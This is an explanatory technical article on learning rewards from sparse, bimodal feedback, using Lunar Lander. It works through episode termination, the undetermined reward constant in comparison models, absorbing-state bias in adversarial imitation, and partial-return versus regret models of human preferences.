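# Reward learning from sparse and bimodal feedback in reinforcement learning

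## What sparse and bimodal rewards are, and why landing is an example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. A programmer normally writes the rule that computes this score. In reward learning, a computer instead infers the rule from people's judgements or examples. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour but struggle to write it as a formula.

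Researchers call a reward sparse if it rarely arrives, and outcomes bimodal if they fall into two clusters. In a task like inserting a plug into a socket, people have almost nothing to judge until the end, when the plug either goes in or does not. By contrast, they can judge how well a robot runs at every moment. Landing a simulated spacecraft has both properties, because there is almost nothing to judge until the craft lands or crashes, and the task is small enough to work through with numbers.

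### One episode of Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a two-dimensional simulation, originally by Oleg Klimov, in which a craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad between two flags. The program that controls the craft, called the agent, receives a description of the current situation, called the state, 50 times per simulated second. The Farama Foundation's official documentation, *Lunar Lander*, lists eight numbers in the state: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and a yes-or-no value for each of the two legs showing whether it touches the ground.

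The agent then takes one of four actions: do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire either of two small side engines that turn the craft. Its rule for choosing is the policy. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) writes the policy as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. After each action, the agent receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the full record of its states and actions is a trajectory. An episode of Lunar Lander ends when the body of the craft hits the ground, the craft drifts off the side of the screen, or it comes to rest.

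The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount matters a good deal when the important reward comes last. At γ = 0.99, a 100-point landing that is 300 steps (six seconds) away adds only about 5 points to the return. The sums below are undiscounted.

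The source file, *lunar_lander.py*, contains the exact standard reward. At each step the program computes a score for the current state:

$$\Phi = -100\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\; - 100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\; - 100\,|\theta| + 10\,c_1 + 10\,c_2$$

Here x and y give the position relative to the pad, v the velocity, θ the tilt, and c₁ and c₂ equal 1 when the corresponding leg touches the ground. The agent receives the change in Φ since the previous step, minus 0.3 points if the main engine fired and 0.03 if a side engine did. So it gains points for getting closer, slowing down and straightening up, and if a leg lifts off again, it loses the 10 points it earned for that contact. Extra reward for intermediate progress is called shaping. On the last step, the agent instead receives a fixed −100 for crashing or leaving the screen, or +100 for coming to rest.

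Suppose the craft starts directly above the pad, moving downward at a speed of 0.3 units. The constants in the file set its starting height at 1.41 units, so Φ starts at about −171. If the craft ends upright and motionless on the pad with both legs down, Φ is +20, a gain of 191 points. According to a comment in the file, its built-in controller typically loses about 30 points for fuel during a landing. After subtracting those points and adding the final +100, the return is about 261, above the 200 points that the Farama Foundation counts as a solution.

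Suppose the agent never fires an engine. The craft gains about 140 points for approaching the pad and loses slightly more for the speed it picks up, so Φ is about −186 just before impact, a net loss of 15 points. The crash subtracts another 100, so the return is about −115.

The changes in Φ add up to its final value minus its starting value, whatever happened in between. So apart from the 30 points for fuel, the 376-point gap between these two episodes comes from how they ended.

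### A dense reward with a sparse ending

The standard Lunar Lander reward is dense. The agent gets an informative number at every step, so success there doesn't show that an algorithm can learn from sparse rewards. In *Advances in Experience Replay*, Tammineedi, Wan and Xu (2018) tested hindsight experience replay on the lander, although the technique is meant for sparse rewards. It relabels failed attempts as successes at some other goal. Their ordinary agent converged after 3,500 episodes, while the one with hindsight replay needed 11,000. They suspect the dense reward caused the slowdown, but their results varied a lot from trial to trial, so this is weak evidence about the technique.

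The reward for the ending is the sparse and bimodal part. Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task with several objectives, splits the reward into four numbers: the ±100 outcome, the shaping, the main-engine fuel and the side-engine fuel. Keeping only the outcome makes the reward sparse.

Papers use different versions of the Lunar Lander reward and disagree about which to call sparse, so readers have to check each paper's definition. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) uses the lander as its example of a dense, shaped reward. Its sparse example is a modified Mountain Car, in which the agent drives up a hill and receives +1 at the top and 0 at every other step. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) calls only the lander's landing-or-crash term sparse. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) treats the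 entire default reward as the sparse condition and adds more shaping near the ground to make the dense one.

Some versions do have sparse rewards. In *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) removes the shaping for distance and keeps the rest: a small penalty for each use of a thruster, 10 points per leg contact and ±100 at the end. Its authors called this variant "extremely challenging" and knew of no algorithm at the time that had solved it from scratch. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, keep most of the standard reward but run every episode for exactly 250 steps, giving the agent −1 for each step after a crash or +1 for each step after a landing.

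An agent may never find a purely sparse landing reward. *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) describes this problem for a simulated planetary lander. If the agent is rewarded only for a soft, accurate, upright landing with almost no rotation, random actions will not produce one in any realistic number of episodes, and no attempt will appear better than another. The paper uses shaping to address this, with a target velocity for each position during the descent.

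### Sparse, scarce and bimodal

A sparse reward is zero, or uninformative, at nearly every time step. The standard Mountain Car task has a sparse reward even though it gives −1 at every step until the car reaches the top, because a constant −1 is no more helpful than zero would be.

Sparse rewards are different from scarce feedback, which means few human labels. A team could label 10,000 landings as successes or failures and have plenty of feedback, but the reward would still be sparse. Another team could have only 15 human judgements about a running robot and hope to recover a reward for every step from them. The two problems often occur together because human time is expensive, but extra labels do not by themselves show which moments of a flight mattered.

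A bimodal return is one whose values cluster around two points, typically one for success and one for failure, with little in between. Here are ten invented episodes under the standard reward, with numbers close to those worked out above:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | landed | crashed | landed | landed | crashed | landed | crashed | landed | crashed | landed |
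| Return | 262 | −115 | 248 | 255 | −128 | 239 | −104 | 271 | −121 | 251 |

The agent lands well six times in ten and crashes the other four. The mean is 105.8, but no episode came within 130 points of it, so someone who saw only the mean might think the agent was consistently mediocre.

If p is the share of successes, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average returns of successes and failures, the variance of the return splits into two parts:

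$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + \text{variance within the two groups}$$

In the table, p = 0.6, μ₁ is about 254 and μ₀ is −117, so the first part comes to about 33,100 and the second to about 93. More than 99 percent of the variation therefore reflects whether the craft landed rather than how well it landed. Returns can be bimodal even when the reward is dense, because bimodality is a property of the episode totals, not of the rewards at each step.

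The word "bimodal" has two other uses in this literature, and they call for different remedies.

Feedback can be bimodal because the people who give it have different goals. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had 24 participants rank Lunar Lander trajectories. Before each ranking, the participant was told either to land softly on the pad (with probability 0.6) or to stay in the air as long as possible (0.4). The learning algorithm did not know which instruction the participant had received. A single reward function fitted to all the rankings would describe neither goal, so the remedy is to learn a separate one for each. In simulations with 100 pairs of artificial raters, the typical error of a model with two reward functions fell as rankings came in, while that of a single-reward model stayed roughly constant.

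The other use concerns rewards that depend on chance. *Achieving Stable Training of Reinforcement Learning Agents in Bimodal Environments* (Hurwitz, Peace and Čevora, 2023) studies a shop that offers discounts. A customer either buys, and the shop earns roughly the discounted price, or leaves, and it earns nothing. The same discount offered to the same kind of customer can produce either result, so a run of bad luck lowers the agent's estimate of a good action. To reduce this effect, Hurwitz et al. average over 1,000 sales attempts before each update. This slowed learning but raised the total reward in all four of their set-ups, though in the largest one the fully trained agent performed slightly worse.

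Some luck also affects a lander's flight, through its initial push and through wind if the user turns that on. But whether it lands or crashes depends mostly on what the agent does, and everyone who judges the flight wants the same outcome. From here on, "bimodal" without further qualification means having two outcomes, one agreed to be good and the other bad.

### Why a stable end state is demanding

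A successful landing is a stable end state that the agent must reach and then keep. The craft must be over the pad, slow in both directions, upright and not spinning, all at the same moment. The engine must also stop at the right time, because the craft drops if the cutoff is too early and lifts off again if it is too late.

In *DreamLander*, Nehma, Quinn and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated 15-tonne craft on the Moon. They count a landing as successful if it is within 2 metres of the target and slower than 0.3 metres per second, and if it meets a half-second condition on how long the feet have been in contact with the ground. They state a success rate of 98 percent, but by their own count 92 of 100 test runs succeeded. Of the eight failures, two exceeded only the speed limit, one exceeded only the position limit, and five exceeded both.

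The landing requirements seem to fail together rather than independently. If they were independent, four requirements that each held in 90 percent of runs would all hold in about 66 percent. Of the eight failed runs, seven missed on speed, six on position, and five on both, whereas independent misses would have coincided in fewer than one run in 100. Eight failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes physical sense, because a craft that arrives fast has little time left to correct its position. When errors compound like this, near misses are rarer than they would be if the errors were independent, and outcomes separate into two groups.

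A definition of success can also easily leave out a condition. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, report 96,656 successes in 100,000 simulated rocket landings. They count a landing as a success if distance from the pad, vertical speed and horizontal speed are all within limits at touchdown. Tilt is not one of the conditions, though it affects the final bonus. By their formula, a rocket that touches down leaning at 50 degrees loses only 20 points from a base of 40 and still counts as a success. The 96.7 percent success rate is a good result for the three conditions they chose, but it does not show that the rocket ends upright.

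The craft also has to stay landed. *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as including the condition that the craft should not take off again after landing. The standard environment gives the +100 only once the craft has stopped moving. A person who sees only the moment of contact cannot tell whether the craft will stay down or bounce.

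Brown and colleagues also test their method on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose reward depends mainly on forward speed. For both running and landing, they generate comparisons between segments, continuous pieces of a trajectory, that are 32 steps long. Almost any 32 steps of running are enough to judge how well the robot runs, and a stumble loses it roughly as much time as the stumble lasts. But 32 steps from the middle of a descent don't show whether the craft will land or crash, and a mistake in the last half second can turn a good descent into a crash.

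### Inferring the reward instead of writing it

Writing a reward for such a task means assigning a weight to every condition and to every way of approaching it, and people find these weights hard to set by hand. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) includes a user study of this problem in Lunar Lander. Mistakes in the weights show up in the agent's behaviour. The agent of Nehma and colleagues learned to hover close to the ground and then slide sideways towards the target, which led to collisions on uneven terrain. They hope to fix this with more tuning. A person can see that this is a poor way to land even if they could not have written the right weights.

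Reward learning starts from that ability. The true reward is the function that expresses what the person wants. The reward model is a function, often a neural network, that a computer fits to the person's feedback and uses in place of the true reward. The feedback can be a comparison, a demonstration or a success label. In a comparison, a person judges which of two trajectories or segments is better. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that shows good behaviour, or bad behaviour if the person marks it as bad. A success label records only whether the craft ended up where it should.

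## Defining the episode: when it ends and what counts after touchdown

Before people compare or demonstrate landings, someone has to decide when an episode ends and what the agent earns afterwards. This choice can determine whether an agent trained on a task with two endings lands, hovers or crashes, because ordinary comparisons don't determine one number in the learned reward.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

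Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring one segment to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. If r̂ is the reward model, and a segment's score is the sum of r̂ over its steps, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_A \hat r \,-\, \sum_B \hat r\right)}}$$

Suppose A and B each have n steps, and we add a constant c to r̂ at every step. Both scores change by nc, so their difference and the predicted probability stay the same. More equal-length comparisons can't determine c, because every value of c fits them equally well.

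Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove this and explain when it matters. If all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every return, and the best policy stays the best. If lengths vary, longer episodes gain or lose more. Here is an invented example, undiscounted, in which the true reward arrives only at the end:

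| Outcome | Steps | True return | Adding 0.2 per step | Subtracting 1.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 60 | −100 | −88 | −166 |
| Landing | 250 | 100 | 150 | −175 |
| Hovering until time runs out | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | −1,100 |

Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step gives hovering the highest total, because it collects the bonus for longest, while subtracting 1.1 favors crashing, which stops the losses soonest. Landing earns the highest total only if the added constant, c, is between about −1.05 and +0.13, and the comparisons don't constrain c to that range.

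When every episode runs for 1,000 steps, the craft stays where it landed or crashed, and the reward model scores those steps too. Adding 0.2 to the reward at each step gives total rewards of 100 for the crash, 300 for the landing and 200 for hovering. Subtracting 1.1 gives −1,200, −1,000 and −1,100. Any constant leaves the ranking of the three unchanged, because it changes every total by the same amount.

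Software still has to use some value of c. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) normalise the learned rewards to a mean of zero, noting that their position is "underdetermined by our learning problem". This did no harm in their experiments, which had no variable-length episodes, but it could do harm on the lander in the table. An agent that only crashes has a mean true reward of −100/60, or −1.67 per step. Centring a perfect reward model on those flights would add 1.67 to every step, so hovering would score 1,667 and landing only 517.

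Comparing whole episodes makes c affect the fit, but the fitted reward can still be wrong. If every pair sets a 250-step landing against a 60-step crash, a reward model that outputs +1 at every step predicts all the answers correctly, yet it scores hovering highest. To rule out this model, people also have to compare landings with long hovers.

Knox and colleagues collected about 1,800 comparisons from crowd workers on a small grid-world delivery task, which ends in success at the destination or in failure at a sheep. When they left out the segments in which an episode ended early, the standard model led to a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. With those segments included, the standard model led to a near-optimal policy every time they trained it on a fifth or a tenth of the data. An alternative model, which assumes that people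 judge how far each decision falls short of the best one, led to a policy that scored 0.999 even without those segments.

### How an ending gives away the task

The rule that ends an episode also contains information about the goal, because its designer knew the goal. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches balancing. In Mountain Car, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so any constant negative reward teaches climbing. The documentation for imitation, a library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, notes that an algorithm can solve both tasks by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

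The lander is harder to solve with a constant reward because its episodes can end in two ways. The agent learns to hover if the reward is always +1, and to crash quickly if it is always −1. But learning to hover is a good part of learning to fly, so a researcher could easily credit human feedback for progress that came from the constant reward.

Christiano and colleagues discuss this leak in their appendix. They found that termination conditions "encode information about the task" even when the agent can't observe the reward, so they removed all variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, they replaced conditions that ended the episode, such as the robot falling over, with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from feedback. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and episode ends from the agent, although the game still restarted. With the same change to the lander task, a crash would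 look to the agent like a jump back to the top of the screen, and only the feedback would show that it was bad.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect in robot learning. In one experiment, the episode ended whenever an expert intervened, and the reward for interventions was always zero. The robot still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode early acted as a penalty because it cut off all later reward.

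The leak can help someone who only wants a craft to land, but it spoils an experiment meant to measure how much an algorithm learns from people. For this reason, the imitation library raises an error by default if a user trains any of three reward-learning algorithms on variable-length episodes. Its documentation allows some exceptions, such as a task with a trivial ending rule and a complex goal, but recommends that researchers disclose the leak prominently.

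### Reward bias in adversarial imitation

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) found a related bias in learning from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Both carry the hidden assumption that the agent earns zero after the episode ends, so −log(1 − D) encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while log D encourages it to end the episode early.

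In their example, the expert goes from the start to the middle to the goal. An agent could instead go from the middle back to the start and then repeat the expert's route. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.301 for each step from start to middle, 0.477 for reaching the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour.

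Kostrikov et al. also trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5 and had therefore learned nothing from demonstrations. The hopper still reached about a third of the expert's return, because a constant positive reward was enough to keep it upright.

The direction of the bias can depend on the implementation. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks in which the agent can end the episode or carry on. The reward is +1 per step in one task and −1 per step in the other. Two implementations of the same adversarial imitation algorithm matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. A third did well on the second task but failed on the first.

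To correct the bias, Kostrikov et al. treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. They learn a reward for this state, r_abs, instead of assuming zero. If the final step itself earns r_last, the return from that step onwards is

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^3 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots$$

The code adds one number to the state description. It equals 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes end up there. In tests on two simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, the agent with the positive reward and no correction failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations, while the corrected version learned quickly. The correction doesn't remove the leak. It only lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally, according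 to the imitation library's documentation.

A lander poses an extra problem because landing and crashing both end in the same absorbing state. If the learned reward for that state is positive, over 1,000 steps the agent collects it 940 times after the crash in the table but only 750 times after the landing.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this weakness in three grid worlds where an episode could also end in failure, for example by touching lava. Agents trained with their own version of the absorbing-state method succeeded in 26, 70 and 76 percent of test runs. Agents trained with a reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D), succeeded in 97, 91 and 97 percent without any absorbing state. Each figure comes from only 60 runs, and the expert's episodes lasted about ten steps. Kostrikov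 et al. had reported that early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so this same reward is mostly negative and the agent learns to end the episode. For a long descent, it is probably safer to keep absorbing states but use separate ones for landing and crashing.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a fixed horizon, where every episode runs for the same number of steps. If the simulator stops at a crash, a small program called a wrapper can repeat the last state until time is up. The reward model has to score these repeated steps. If the software gives them zero reward instead, the constant c applies only to the steps before the ending, and hovering or crashing can again earn the highest total reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends fixed horizons for comparing algorithms. A fixed horizon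 takes more computing time, because a 60-step crash now runs for 1,000 steps, and the agent learns very little from the last 940. A horizon that is too short also cuts off slow but good landings.

With a fixed horizon, the agent can also receive reward for each step it spends in the end state. Brown and colleagues' lander, for example, receives +1 per step after a landing and −1 per step after a crash. This suits a stable end state. If the simulation keeps running after touchdown, a craft that bounces stops earning reward until it settles again. But the total reward also depends on timing. Landing 50 steps sooner adds 50 points, which may encourage riskier descents. An agent that can't land yet loses fewer points if it delays the crash, so it may learn to hover instead.

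Explicit absorbing states let the learned reward cover what happens after the episode ends without simulating every step. They usually need a wrapper too, and Jena and colleagues note that users can't always modify the environment. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the method turns a finite task into an infinite one. Small errors in the absorbing state's reward then matter more, because at γ = 0.99 that reward is multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) = 99, and an error of 0.1 changes the return by about 10.

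Researchers disagree about how to compute that sum. Kostrikov et al. tried the closed formula and found it much less stable than building up the value step by step. *RAPID* (2025), which trains drones to fly at high speed, reports that the step-by-step approach is often unstable when flights frequently end at a goal or in a collision. *RAPID* builds on *LS-IQ* (2023), which relies on the policy being unable to change the absorbing state's value and also clips its value estimates. Anyone using absorbing states should probably try both methods.

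Another remedy changes which segments people compare. Knox and colleagues fix the absorbing state's reward at zero and include segments that run past the end of an episode. Suppose the episode ends 20 steps into one 32-step segment and doesn't end during another. The constant now counts 20 times in the first and 32 times in the second, so it no longer cancels, and the comparison gives some information about it. This method assumes that people value the time after the end at zero. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, for instance when finishing a task frees a robot for other work.

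For a lander, these segments should include the touchdown. If people compared only what came afterwards, they would presumably rank a landed craft above a hovering one, and a hovering one above a wreck. A reward model that gives zero to both the landed craft and the wreck cannot fit both preferences.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine how well this remedy works. They assume that people judge decisions, so the function learned from their answers approximates the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action in each state should then score exactly 0. In 30 random grid worlds, adding transitions from the absorbing state moved the best action's learned score closer to 0, but not all the way.

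The remaining error matters when an agent uses this function as its reward. Knox and colleagues examined loops, or paths that return to their starting state. An agent can circle forever if some loop has a positive total reward, but it will end the episode if every loop has a negative total. They compared agents that used the function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop rule predicted which agent would do better in 73 of those. Hovering in place is close to a loop, so a positive learned reward over a few seconds of steady hovering is a warning sign that the agent may keep hovering instead of landing. Knox and colleagues caution that even with the added transitions, "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced".

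Some fixes only suit tasks that end in a particular way. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robot tasks in which the episode ends on success. A positive learned reward encourages the agent to "stay alive" and never finish these tasks, and the solution is to shift the reward so that it is always negative. On a lander, the same shift could make a quick crash the best option, as in the last column of the table.

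### Discounting and time limits

Discounting also affects how much the ending matters. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard equivalence between discounting by γ and moving to a zero-reward absorbing state with probability 1 − γ at each step. At 50 steps per second, the average time before entering that state is two seconds for γ = 0.99 and 20 seconds for γ = 0.999.

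Heavy discounting can hide a bad constant. Here are the returns from the variable-length example with 0.2 added to every step:

| Discount factor | Crash | Landing | Hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | −88 | 150 | 200 |
| 0.999 | −83 | 122 | 126 |
| 0.99 | −46 | 27 | 20 |

Landing gives the highest return with a discount factor of 0.99. Without the constant, though, the landing would add only 8 points to the return at the start of the flight, while the crash would subtract 55, so the agent would have far more reason to put off a crash than to land. Knox and colleagues used 0.999 in their 2022 experiments for a different reason. A bad policy can go on forever without ending the episode, and without discounting its return would be minus infinity. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the same precaution.

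*Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for Gymnasium, the library that includes Lunar Lander, distinguishes termination, when the task itself is over, from truncation, when something outside the task, such as a clock, stops the episode. The difference matters because learning code estimates the value of a step from its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The code sets that next value to zero after a termination but should keep it after a truncation. If a programmer marks the time limit as a termination, a craft resting safely on the pad appears to lose all its future reward when the clock runs out. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* treats each intervention as a truncation.

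### A procedure for the lander

1. List every way an episode can stop. The lander can come to rest, crash, leave the screen or run out of time. Mark only the last as a truncation.

2. Choose a fixed horizon that covers the slowest acceptable landing and enough time to confirm that the craft stays down. If a landing may take 400 steps and the craft must then rest for two seconds, the horizon is 500 steps.

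3. Keep the simulation running after touchdown so that a bounce counts. If it has to stop, repeat the final state with separate markers for landed and crashed, and let the reward model score both. If episodes must vary in length, fix the reward after a landing at zero and learn the reward after a crash.

4. Set the discount factor so that the ending still matters at the start. For a reward 500 steps away to keep at least half its value, γ must be at least 0.9986. If there are few demonstrations, also test shorter effective horizons. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the horizon can limit overfitting when data are scarce, and they choose it by cross-validation, which means checking each candidate on demonstrations held back from training.

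5. Show people some segments that continue past touchdown, including bounces and crashes, and pair some of them with hovering.

6. Use the reward model to score a crash, a landing and a long hover, then add and subtract a constant. If the order changes, some part of the software still treats the episodes as having different lengths. Next, train one agent on a reward of +1 at every step and another on −1. With a fixed horizon, neither should learn anything about landing or staying in the air. If one does, the endings are still leaking information.

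## Collecting comparisons: what to show people and what their answers mean

Once the episode is defined, people can compare pairs of flights. Their answers can't teach a reward model that landing is better than crashing unless some pairs contain one landing and one crash. Early in training, most pairs contain two crashes because an untrained agent crashes nearly every time.

### How often a pair shows success against failure

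Suppose a share p of episodes succeed and the software draws two at random. The chance that the first lands and the second crashes is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

$$P(\text{one success, one failure}) = 2p(1-p)$$

When the agent lands in 2% of attempts (p = 2%), 3.9% of comparisons pair a landing with a crash, or about 20 of 500. Nearly all the other 480 show two crashes. The share of mixed pairs is zero at p = 0, however many comparisons people make, and peaks at one half when p = 50%. It falls again as the agent improves further, because at p = 98% crashes are as rare as landings were at 2%.

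Comparing segments yields less information because most segments miss the touchdown. In a 250-step episode, a 32-step segment can start at any of 219 steps. If the craft touches down mid-episode, 32 of these 219 segments, or about 15%, contain the touchdown. The rater sees a landing against a crash only if both segments in a pair contain a touchdown, which happens about 2% of the time even when one flight landed and the other crashed.

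| Share of successes | Episode pairs with one landing and one crash, per 500 | Segment pairs that show both touchdowns, per 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 90 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 250 | 5.3 |

Keeping the simulation running after touchdown lets many more windows show the result. If the craft touches down at step 150, another 69 windows show only the aftermath, either a craft at rest or a wreck. Counting those, 46% of windows show the result, and the last figure in the table rises from 5 to 53. If the episode stops at touchdown, only one window includes the touchdown.

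If software records how each flight ended, researchers can also deliberately pair landings with crashes. Among 1,000 flights with 20 landings, there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, but they all reuse the same 20 landings, so the answers provide much of the same information. Choosing pairs this way also uses success labels, which a researcher should disclose if the experiment is meant to test learning from comparisons alone.

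### Whole episodes or segments

People who compare whole episodes always see the outcomes, but their answers don't show which moments mattered. Comparing shorter segments narrows that down, though the segments often leave out the outcome.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which would be 50 to 100 steps of Lunar Lander. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips, the time they took grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team chose the shortest clips for which this held. Compared with earlier work on whole trajectories, they collected about 100 times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time. But short clips could be confusing,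 which may be why their agent never beat the first level of the Atari game Q*bert with human feedback.

Knox and colleagues varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 simulated grid worlds. When both the simulated answers and the learner used the sum of rewards in a segment, longer segments clearly improved the result with noiseless answers and somewhat improved it with noisy ones.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories because people judging a segment don't seem to add up the rewards inside it. Whole trajectories do make credit assignment (deciding which steps earned the outcome) harder.

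### Partial return and regret

The standard Bradley–Terry model scores a segment by the sum of its rewards, called its partial return. The alternative from Knox and colleagues scores it by regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the return that a perfect agent would earn from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment from s₀ to sₙ is

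$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the partial return. The probability of preferring A to B is again a logistic function, this time of regret(B) − regret(A). Perfect flying has zero regret. If chance affects the results, the definition compares each action with the best available one, so bad luck doesn't add to regret.

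Here are four invented clips from a lander that earns +1 for landing, −1 for crashing and nothing before that:

| Clip | V* at start | Reward in clip | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady descent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: dive that becomes unrecoverable | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| C: crash that was already unavoidable | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: soft touchdown | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has earned the same reward so far in clips A and B, but in B it is about to crash. The partial return model predicts that a rater would choose between them at random, while the regret model predicts that the rater would pick A 88% of the time. The regret model does badly on clips C and D. C ends in a crash and D in a landing, but both have zero regret because nothing the agent did in either clip made matters worse, so the model predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either. The partial return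 model predicts an 88% chance that the rater picks D.

The two models agree when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. A team can therefore avoid choosing between the models by giving both flights the same initial push and showing each flight in full.

### How people actually answered

Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers the rewards of their grid-world delivery task as dollar amounts, then asked them to compare three-step segments. They kept 1,812 answers and scored the partial return and regret models by the average negative logarithm of the probability each gave to the actual answer, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Partial return typically gave the actual answer a probability of 54% and regret 56%, so regret is better but neither model predicts individual answers well.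 The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap might be different on randomly chosen pairs.

A formula with free weights did better still, at 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the value of the final state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state. Regret would require weights of 1, 1 and −1. So these raters counted the value of the final state almost fully, but adjusted for the value of the starting state only about half as much as regret assumes. For the four clips above, these weights give A a higher score than B and D a higher score than C, which is probably how most people would answer.

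Of 143 recruits, 58 failed a comprehension test. The researchers dropped 35 of the remaining 85 because they had at least once preferred hitting a sheep, which counted as failing the task, to not hitting one. Some of those 35 were presumably inattentive, but the cleaned data can't show how often ordinary raters get success and failure the wrong way round, which is a serious weakness here.

When Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to the human answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model, but only with small training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons. They also generated 100 random grid worlds in which each model answered the comparisons and then learned from its own answers. With 30 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 worlds and partial return in 73. With 3,000, the counts were 96 and 91. This experiment tests how informative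 the answers would be if people followed each model exactly, but not whether they do. When the researchers swapped the answers, the partial return model learned better from regret-based answers than the regret model did from partial-return ones. Regret is also slower to compute, because the learner has to estimate V* for each candidate reward.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that reading answers as regret works only if the rater's beliefs about the environment are correct. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks that a craft tilted at 30 degrees can't recover, and so prefers clips that end upright. A learner that knows the true physics must explain this preference some other way, perhaps by inventing a penalty for tilt. Marklund and Van Roy instead use the bootstrapped return:

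$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

Here V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits r and V together, so V can account for the rater's mistaken beliefs without distorting r. Under two axioms, the recovered r provably ranks behaviour as the person would. The proof assumes that the future the rater imagines settles into the same long-run pattern from any state. A craft that stays landed or wrecked forever violates this assumption, unless the rater imagines the flights starting over.

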